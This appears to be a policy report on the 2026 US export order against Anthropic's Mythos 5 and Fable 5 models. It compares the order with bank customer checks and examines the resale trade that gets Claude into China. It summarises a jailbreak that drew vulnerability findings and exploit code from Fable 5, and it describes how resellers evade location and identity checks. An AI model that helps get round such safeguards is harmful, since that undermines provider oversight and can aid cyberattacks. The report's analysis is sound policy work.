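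### The risk the government saw, and Anthropic's tests

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The worry has a reasonable basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed enough of them would give the public something close to Mythos 5. Sacks took this view of Amazon's finding, saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

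Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The company said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic then tested other models, and several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says that every model it tested reproduced Fable 5's demonstration of the single exploit, and it names eight of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

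The result for Kimi K2.7 is the most relevant to the government's stated fear, because if a Chinese model can produce the same findings, Chinese military intelligence gains little by getting them from Fable 5. Anthropic's reading also has some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's staff had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

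Still, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also measured only what Amazon's researchers obtained with the jailbreak, and a determined attacker might obtain more. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the identification of flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until its fuller account at the end of the month.

The government has published no comparable evidence for its more serious reading. Kessler told the House committee that the United States makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards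 justified a worldwide ban.

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. This is consistent with retaliation, but the government may also have believed that Anthropic had ignored a warning about a specific flaw.

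Even if the government was right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. The jailbreak worked for anyone who knew the prompt. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak but denied the model to a Canadian accountant. A Chinese intelligence officer could have tried to use an account in an American's name. The order stopped such people only because Anthropic went further than it required and cut off all users.

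### A list of approved organisations

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

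Access for those users now depended on their employer instead of their nationality. A Chinese citizen working for an American company on the list could use Mythos 5, but a British citizen at a British bank that was not on the list could not. This rule is far easier to enforce, because Anthropic has to recognise only a limited number of organisations, each of which already knows who works for it.

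The employer test also relies on each organisation to control its own staff. Someone without the right passport can try to gain access by getting a job at a listed company. The quoted exemption refers to employees, and it is unclear whether it also covers foreign contractors.

The original order did not require a licence for use by US citizens within the United States, so an American company left off the annex arguably needed no permission if its staff were all US citizens. But Anthropic said it was restoring access for "the approved set", so in practice the annex determined who could have the model at all. Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex at any time.

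The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report.

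None of these measures required Anthropic to find out anyone's nationality. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order lasted 18 days, too short for a court to rule on whether it was lawful. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

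Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the provision is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

The larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model's weights. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June 2026.

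Commerce has at least two possible answers. One is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's replies to gain some of Claude's ability without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

Alternatively, as Rozenshtein suggests, some of the model's replies may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations control certain tools for cyberattacks, so detailed instructions for building one might count as technology under those rules. This argument seems more promising, because a user plainly does receive the reply. But it would more naturally support a ban on particular replies than on the whole model, and Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those replies. Lutnick's letter restricted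 the models and did not mention individual replies.

Some members of Congress evidently thought the existing law fell short. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who access controlled American technology over a network. Senator Dave McCormick's office announced the Senate version in December 2025 and said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its version 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step on record.

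In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a regulation that, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), restricts China's remote access to advanced computing power. Renting chips to train a model is different from asking a hosted model a question, so the regulation does not obviously settle the dispute over Fable 5.

The one known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (MLex, 2026) reported that Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" and argued that the order went beyond what the export-control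 statute allows. Legion also invoked a rule in the emergency-powers statute that protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's replies.

There is no public report of a ruling. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what it had asked the court to undo. For that reason, a judge could dismiss the case. Legion could respond that Commerce has kept the right to impose the restriction again.

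### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would limit the initial release of its new GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and describes these partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said the arrangement was the best route to wider availability but should not become "the long-term default".

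The government got this result without an is-informed letter and before the models reached the public. OpenAI never had to sort existing users by nationality because these models had none. It could start with a short list and add to it, which is much easier than removing some people from a service that is already public. The drawback is that everyone outside the list has to wait.

Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, which directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also agree on trusted partners for early access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the framework amounted to compulsory pre-approval and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration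 had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

Kessler's testimony that month casts doubt on whether the executive order's process is voluntary. He told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow that process. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the June letter and did not have to.

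The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that wants to use a new model therefore cannot look up how to qualify, and outsiders have no published standard for judging whether the government has admitted or excluded the wrong organisations.

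### Controlling where companies install their models

A government could avoid the problem Anthropic faced in June by controlling where companies install their models instead of who uses them. A company would need permission to put a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreign nationals use it through a website, app or API.

The authorities would then mainly have to watch a limited number of companies, and no provider would have to ask its users for a passport. But such a rule would not address the risk behind the June order, because a foreign intelligence service could still ask the hosted model anything.

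## How banks check their customers, and how well it works

Banks routinely establish who their customers are, for millions of people, and monitor their accounts afterwards, which is close to what Anthropic could not do on 12 June 2026. Governments require this because criminals need the banking system to move large sums. Bankers call the procedure customer due diligence, or "know your customer", and Feldman and colleagues used it as the model for their proposed checks on biological design tools.

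The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering. Under its recommendations, a bank should verify each customer's identity from independent sources, find the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer, understand what the account is for, and monitor it. It should check risky customers more closely than safe ones, which FATF calls the risk-based approach. More than 180 countries have committed to the standard. FATF reviews how well each country enforces the rules and can blacklist those that fail, but it does not inspect banks itself.

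### Opening an account in the United States

Under *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a bank must collect four facts from an individual before opening an account: name, date of birth, address and an identification number. Americans give a taxpayer number. Foreigners may give a passport number or a US taxpayer number, so a bank can complete the check without learning the customer's nationality.

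The bank then verifies the customer's identity until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can examine an unexpired photo document such as a driving licence, or compare the customer's details with a credit agency's records, a public database or references from other banks. The rule lets the bank do this within a reasonable time after the account opens, so some customers can use an account before they have been verified. The bank must have a procedure that sets out when it will refuse or close an account, and when it will report the customer, if verification fails. It must also compare customers with the government's lists of known or suspected terrorists.

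Companies are harder to check because the people behind them may not be the people who sign the forms. Under the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, whoever opens the account must name every person who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. A consultancy whose four owners hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would have to name the two largest owners and a manager. If five partners owned 20% each, it would have to name only the manager.

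The bank verifies the identity of the people named as owners, and photocopies of their documents are enough. But it may take the customer's word that these people are the owners, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on that. A criminal who lists a cousin as the owner can therefore pass a check that the bank has carried out correctly.

After these checks, the bank works out what sort of activity to expect and gives the customer a risk profile. The eCFR also requires it to monitor the account for suspicious transactions and to update its customer information based on the risk. If the consultancy said it would receive a few client payments a month, but then deposited $9,500 in cash 40 times, the bank's software should raise an alert. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a run of deposits just below that figure suggests someone is avoiding the report.

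An analyst who cannot explain the deposits files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The bank generally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer about the report. Federal law protects the bank from being sued over it. The bank must also keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, so investigators can still find out who held the account.

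A bank may rely on another institution's identity check instead of repeating it, but this requires considerably more than a promise in a reseller's contract. The other institution must be under federal supervision and have a duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and it must certify every year that it is doing so.

### Changes since 2025

Recent US changes have cut some of the paperwork on company owners while encouraging banks to scrutinize immigrants more closely. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a new federal register. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, notes that the administration had eliminated most of this reporting even as it prepared new rules on what banks must find out about owners. A full register would have let banks check what corporate customers say about who owns them.

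In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to check a company's owners again each time it opened another account. According to Mayer Brown's *More is Not Always Better* (2026), banks must still check when a company opens its first account and whenever they learn something that gives them reason to doubt the earlier information. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association strongly supported the change. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that supervisors distinguish between a badly designed programme and a sound one that a bank runs badly. It would also let banks put more resources into higher risks than into lower ones.

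The White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (19 May 2026) directed the Treasury to strengthen customer checks. Under the order, banks should be able to ask about immigration status and permission to work where other signs of risk justify it. FinCEN's resulting proposal of 17 November would confirm that banks may ask these questions about the owners of corporate customers, stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number, and make the February change permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says that collecting the same facts repeatedly brings "little value" and much friction. But the firm warns banks to be careful with immigration questions, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking. Comments on the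 proposal are due by 19 January 2027.

None of the proposal's three main changes would stop a bank from taking a company's word about who owns it.

### 7,466 emails asking for a company

A shell company has no business of its own but can hold a bank account, which makes it useful to anyone who wants to hide their identity. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. Specialised firms and lawyers set them up for a fee, and under the FATF standard these providers are supposed to know who their customers are. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether they do.

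The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked the provider to set up a company and stressed confidentiality, and nearly every version asked what identity documents the provider would need. The researchers randomly assigned the versions to providers so that differences in the replies would reflect differences between the customers.

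In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. A second consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, a combination that should suggest bribery. A third was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which official guidance treats as a warning sign of terrorist financing. In other emails, a low-risk customer mentioned the identification rules and possible penalties, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

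Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document. About 22% asked for no identity document. The results for the international group, which contained only 63 American providers, show that the customer's profile mattered little.

| Version of the email | No reply | Offered a company with no identity document (share of all emails) | Asked for certified identification (share of replies) |
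| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk customer | 45% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 8.9% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 5.4% | 37% |
| Mention of penalties | 50% | 7.6% | 32% |
| Offer of extra payment | 50% | 6.0% | 28% |

Findley and colleagues conclude that providers were less likely to demand certified documents from the customer who looked corrupt. That is true as a share of all emails, but mainly because fewer providers replied to him. Among those that did, the difference almost disappears. The safer reading is that some providers avoided a risky customer by not answering, while those willing to do business asked for about the usual documents. Most failures to reply had nothing to do with risk, however, since more than 90% of the providers that had not replied also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers.

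A determined customer could also keep trying. Findley and colleagues calculate that a low-risk customer would have to email 11.5 providers, on average, before one offered a company without asking for identity documents. A customer who looked like a terrorist financier would have to email 18.5.

The differences between countries are more encouraging. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without documents, and several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records of asking for them. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to find one that didn't ask for documents, but only about eight in rich, developed countries. The United States did not license or regulate its providers, and in the separate American sample only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarised documents. Congress later tried to deal with this problem through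 the register of owners that the Treasury largely gave up in 2025.

Mentioning an enforcer made providers stricter only when they had reason to fear it. When emails to American providers mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure, the share offering a company without asking for documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning FATF penalties to providers abroad had no significant effect on that share.

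The experiment measured what providers said they would require. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some providers might have asked for more before completing a sale. The experiment also tested firms that sell companies, many of them small and unregulated, rather than banks, which have more to lose.

### The same test on banks

For the later study, the researchers approached banks directly and used real companies. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), published by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes the 12 shell companies that the researchers registered around the world. Two were in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, to test the effect of a tax-haven address, and others were in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, to suggest a risk of corruption.

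According to *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), the researchers emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, three months apart. They also wrote once to each of about 7,000 firms that help customers open accounts. The emails described a consultancy that wanted an account for international transfers, and asked what it would cost, how long it would take and which documents were required. The researchers varied the stated past business from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would take more risk for a richer customer. This time, the emails' claims about the companies were true.

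Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Banking bad?* (2024) that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies in whether they engaged with the customer, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The amount of money on offer made no real difference either. Before publication, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to respond strongly to risk. The researchers suggest that large organisations answer requests for accounts by routine, with standard emails and checklists that leave staff little room to distinguish between customers.

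A bank that asked everyone for a certified passport copy would also count as insensitive to risk, and that would not be a bad result. Some banks may also assess risk only after the first email, when the application reaches a specialist. But the study does undermine the idea that front-line staff will notice a suspicious applicant and apply stricter checks. Similarly, in 2011 the regulator of British banks found that over half had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some explained this by saying the customers were "very nice".

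Incentives, as well as routine, may affect how well banks check their customers. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) compared US banks' suspicious-activity reports with the banks' exposure to shale gas growth in other states. Banks with more exposure filed fewer reports, although drilling in another state should not change how many criminals bank locally. The researchers conclude that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other.

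### What banks report and what the authorities seize

In an analysis released in January 2024, FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42%, involved identity. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. Most concerned impersonation, and others involved stolen login details or ways around the verification process. The 42% figure covers only what banks noticed and chose to report. It includes attempts they stopped as well as fraud that succeeded, so it doesn't measure what share of false identities gets through.

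Estimates suggest that the system intercepts very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime concluded in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that European Union countries ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

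These numbers depend on guesses about how much criminal money exists, which nobody can count directly. This weakens any comparison between 0.2% and 1.1%, but even if the UN had overestimated the total by a factor of five, the interception rate would still be only 1%.

Defenders of the checks argue, more convincingly, that seizures are the wrong measure because they leave out the checks' other effects. Some criminals never apply for an account because they would have to show a passport. Others pay people to open accounts for them, and those people can become witnesses. When the police do catch someone, they can see from the bank's records who opened the account and where the money went.

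It is reasonable to defend the checks as a deterrent, but deterrence is hard to test because nobody can count the people who never applied. The American providers' response to the Internal Revenue Service in the shell-company experiment gives a little support for deterrence, but the people deterred were the providers rather than their customers.

Collecting this evidence also takes banks a lot of work. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed its members and others. In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of the reports. The banks want lighter rules, so they have an interest in low follow-up figures. A report that nobody follows up at the time may also become useful years later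 if another bank reports the same person.

### TD Bank

In the largest recent American case, TD Bank failed mainly at monitoring transactions. In October 2024, it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the bank secrecy laws and to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Its automated system excluded whole categories of payment, including most cheques. Executives had also barred year-to-year increases in the budget, even as profits and risks grew.

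Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One of them moved over $470 million, largely by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia.

Better passport checks would have done little to stop any of this, because the account holders could be real people with real documents, and the bank's own staff helped some of the launderers. The monitoring failure also lasted over six years, in an industry with regulators, examiners and heavy penalties.

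### Forged and AI-made documents

Cheap AI image tools have made it easier to attack the identity check itself. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks about deepfakes, meaning convincing AI-made images, video and audio. It said that reports of their suspected use had risen since 2023, and that criminals were altering or generating pictures for driving licences and passports. The criminals combined these with stolen or invented personal details to open accounts, which they used to receive the proceeds of fraud.

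The warning lists signs that staff can look for. The face may look much younger than the stated date of birth suggests, for example, or may match a picture in an online gallery of AI-made faces. During a live video check, a customer might use software that feeds a recording to the webcam, or claim repeated technical trouble and ask to switch to another method. FinCEN said that banks often found the fakes only when they rechecked documents they had already accepted. In those cases the first check had failed, though the second was still useful if the bank could freeze the account.

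Journalists showed that this could take little skill. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media paid $15 for a picture of a false driving licence from a site called OnlyFake, which claimed to use neural networks. The picture showed the card lying on a carpet, as if photographed at home. 404 Media used a different OnlyFake picture, of a British passport, to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. One success doesn't show how well the average check works, and a system that reads the chip in a real passport would be much harder to fool than one that accepts a photograph.

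Genuine documents may be the larger problem. The White House order cites a FinCEN analysis of Chinese money-laundering networks, in which foreign passport holders used US accounts to help launder money. The analysis drew on about 137,000 bank reports covering 2020 to 2024 and counted over $312 billion in suspicious transactions, which is not the same as proven laundering. An account holder who lends a real identity to a criminal network passes the same check as an honest customer. The checks still produced evidence, because FinCEN could describe the networks only after banks had recorded who held the accounts and reported what they did.

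### Why an accurate check flags mostly honest people

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, which would be a very good result for this kind of check.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
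| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged applicants are malicious, so if the company rejects everyone it flags, it turns away about 105 honest people for each malicious one. Having a person review each case for half an hour instead would take around 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working for a year. A large company can afford that, but the reviewers will mostly see innocent applicants and may start approving applicants by habit.

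The company could add a second check of the same accuracy and reject only people who failed both. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 100 honest applicants would lose access instead of 9,999, but nearly ten malicious ones would get in instead of five. In practice the mistakes would often be related, since a good forged passport may fool both checks.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. If each malicious applicant could try three times under different names, with the same 5% chance of success each time, about 14 of the 100 would get in. With 14 attempts each, about half would. The same arithmetic applies to the researchers' emails to company sellers. A provider therefore has to recognise people it has already rejected.

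The same check works much better on a smaller group with a higher share of bad applicants. Suppose only 10,000 people apply to a specialised programme, including the 100 malicious ones. The check would still catch 95 of them, but would flag only 99 honest applicants, so about half of those flagged would be malicious. Careful human review is therefore easier for a programme limited to a narrow profession than for a service open to everyone.

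### What banks have that AI providers lack

Every American bank has the same basic legal duties, so a customer whom one bank rejects should face a similar check at the next. A bank that neglects those duties risks penalties on the scale of TD's, and its employees may face prosecution. FinCEN receives reports from the whole industry and can connect accounts that look unremarkable individually. The law also protects banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering.

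AI providers have nothing as developed as the banks' checks. US sanctions law bars them, like other American companies, from serving people on the government's sanctions lists. But checking a name against a list achieves little if the user can make up the name, and the rules that require banks to identify their customers do not cover AI services. Anthropic has chosen to check the identity of some users and already faces a trade in verified accounts.

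Governments could extend the duty to identify customers beyond banks. According to PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), five US agencies proposed in June 2026 that companies issuing stablecoins, digital money tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, should run customer identification programmes. A similar rule for AI would stop careful providers from losing customers to careless ones. An agency would also need to be able to inspect providers, since the shell-company results suggest that the duty has little effect without inspection.

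Even with such a rule, an AI provider would have less time than a bank to stop misuse. Laundering hundreds of millions of dollars takes many transactions over months or years, and each gives the bank another chance to notice. The bank can freeze what is left in the account, and a court can order the seizure of money that has moved elsewhere. A user who wants working code for a cyberattack may need only a single session, and closing the account will not get the code back. Verifying the user "within a reasonable time" after the account opens, and then taking 30 days to file a report, would be far too slow.

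Distillation is closer to money laundering in this respect, because a rival laboratory has to keep accounts open, pay for them and send requests in bulk. The provider can monitor this activity even after the identity check has failed.

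## Claude in China: exclusion by location and ownership, and the resale market

Anthropic has never sold Claude in mainland China, but many programmers there use it anyway. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies prefer it to domestic models for writing code. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many people quickly posted on Chinese social media that they had tried it. An unknown number of people in China had already used the model despite Anthropic's ban before the Commerce Department's order arrived.

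### How the controls built up

Anthropic opened Claude to the public in July 2023 only in the United States and Britain, according to *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans. The company has since added many countries. Its consumer terms allow people to use Claude only in line with its policy on supported regions.

The early checks relied on indirect evidence of location. Anthropic accepts only phone numbers from supported places at sign-up and expects a customer's billing address to match the country of the payment card. These checks stop people who have neither a foreign number nor a foreign card, unless someone else supplies both.

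In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership rule because Chinese firms had been using Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) bars any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what the people working there would prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to train competing models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

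The rule clearly excludes a Singapore company in which a Shenzhen firm holds 60%. The rule is less clear if the Shenzhen firm holds 70% of a holding company that holds 60% of the Singapore one. Multiplying the two stakes gives 42%, which is under the limit, but the Shenzhen firm has a majority at each step and so controls the company. The announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect stakes, though its broader wording about control would probably cover this case. The 50% test would not exclude a start-up that two Chinese citizens own personally, because the test counts only stakes held by companies.

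In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification, either when they want certain capabilities or when their account looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital versions. The user may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and holds the images. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly.

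Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that a revised privacy policy, effective from 8 July, provided for identity checks on the free, Pro and Max plans but not on business subscriptions. By August Anthropic had added a check for organisations, in which a representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number and shows personal identification. The required information doesn't include the organisation's owners, although the September 2025 rule depends on ownership. Anthropic can look up the registration number, but it then has the same difficulty as a bank in identifying the owners behind holding companies and nominees.

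Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), it excludes people and businesses in unsupported areas, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas. Anthropic may check a user's identity after access from an unsupported area or after unauthorised resale. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the trade in verified accounts, notes that mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau are not on the list of supported places.

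### Passports and a rule about location

Since the policy depends on where people are and not on their citizenship, a Chinese citizen living in Paris should be eligible and an American living in Shanghai should not. A passport is poor evidence of eligibility because it shows nationality but not where the holder now lives. Some driving licences show an address, but it may be years out of date. The identity check can therefore confirm that a real person is behind the account without establishing whether that person is allowed to use it.

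Users have reported inconsistent decisions. One paying subscriber said that a review accepted a Chinese passport, but Anthropic later withdrew access anyway. Another said they were approved on 31 October, reviewed again on 12 November and then had their account closed. Others said they kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

People with Russian documents had made similar complaints in October, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. If Anthropic suspended that account because of the subscriber's passport, it excluded someone a location-based rule should allow. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

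These reports come from users themselves, mostly on social media, where people who lose access have more reason to post than people who keep it. Users may also omit or not know about other evidence Anthropic had, such as a login from Shanghai. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed after those checks.

In one of the stranger cases Yuan collected, a long-standing user in China who had prepared for a ban over location lost the account because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18. In another, a user took no precautions, and all three of the user's accounts kept working even though the computer was set to Shanghai time and the Chinese language and Claude's saved notes recorded that the user was in mainland China. If this is true, Anthropic doesn't act on every sign of location it has. That may be deliberate,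 since a language setting is weak evidence of location and Anthropic now offers Claude in simplified Chinese.

The company's overall figures show how many accounts it closes but not how many of those closures are mistakes. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide for all kinds of violation, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, or about 11%. That 11% isn't an error rate, because people who run disposable accounts rarely appeal and some honest users give up. Some successful appeals should also have failed. Chinese users have traded template appeal letters since at least 2024, including one with an invented story about an American on a business trip, and Yuan reports that a user who followed such a template got an old account back.

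### Transfer stations

Most of the trade that Qian investigated uses transfer stations to avoid the problem of holding an account in China. A transfer station is a server outside the country that takes a customer's request, passes it to Anthropic through an account the reseller controls, and sends back the answer. The customer pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app and needs neither a foreign card nor a Claude account.

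Qian describes a supply chain in which hardly anyone does every job. Suppliers provide accounts, phone numbers and payment methods. Resellers spread requests across a pool of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. Customers include professors, students, individual developers and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy access in bulk. If Anthropic shuts down one reseller, the suppliers and customers remain, and a new reseller can start within hours.

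The resale trade is technically illegal in China too, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment. Small operators mostly escape punishment, but the risk grows with the size of the business. Chinese law may therefore help keep the market split among many small sellers, which makes the trade harder for Anthropic to stop.

Resellers usually charge about one yuan for usage that costs a dollar at Anthropic's official rates. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, and Qian found prices as low as 10% of the official rate. These prices are low for a smuggled product, which one would normally expect to cost more than the legal one.

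Qian gives three explanations. First, resellers get access cheaply by exploiting discounts, free credit and flat-rate subscriptions, and some use stolen cards, though nobody knows how many. Second, some resellers cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model or inflating the usage they bill for. Third, resellers earn income from the records of conversations, which pass through their servers. A programmer's session with Claude is good material for training another model because it contains real engineering problems and solutions that the programmer has tested. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resale is a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from these records. She could not verify who buys them.

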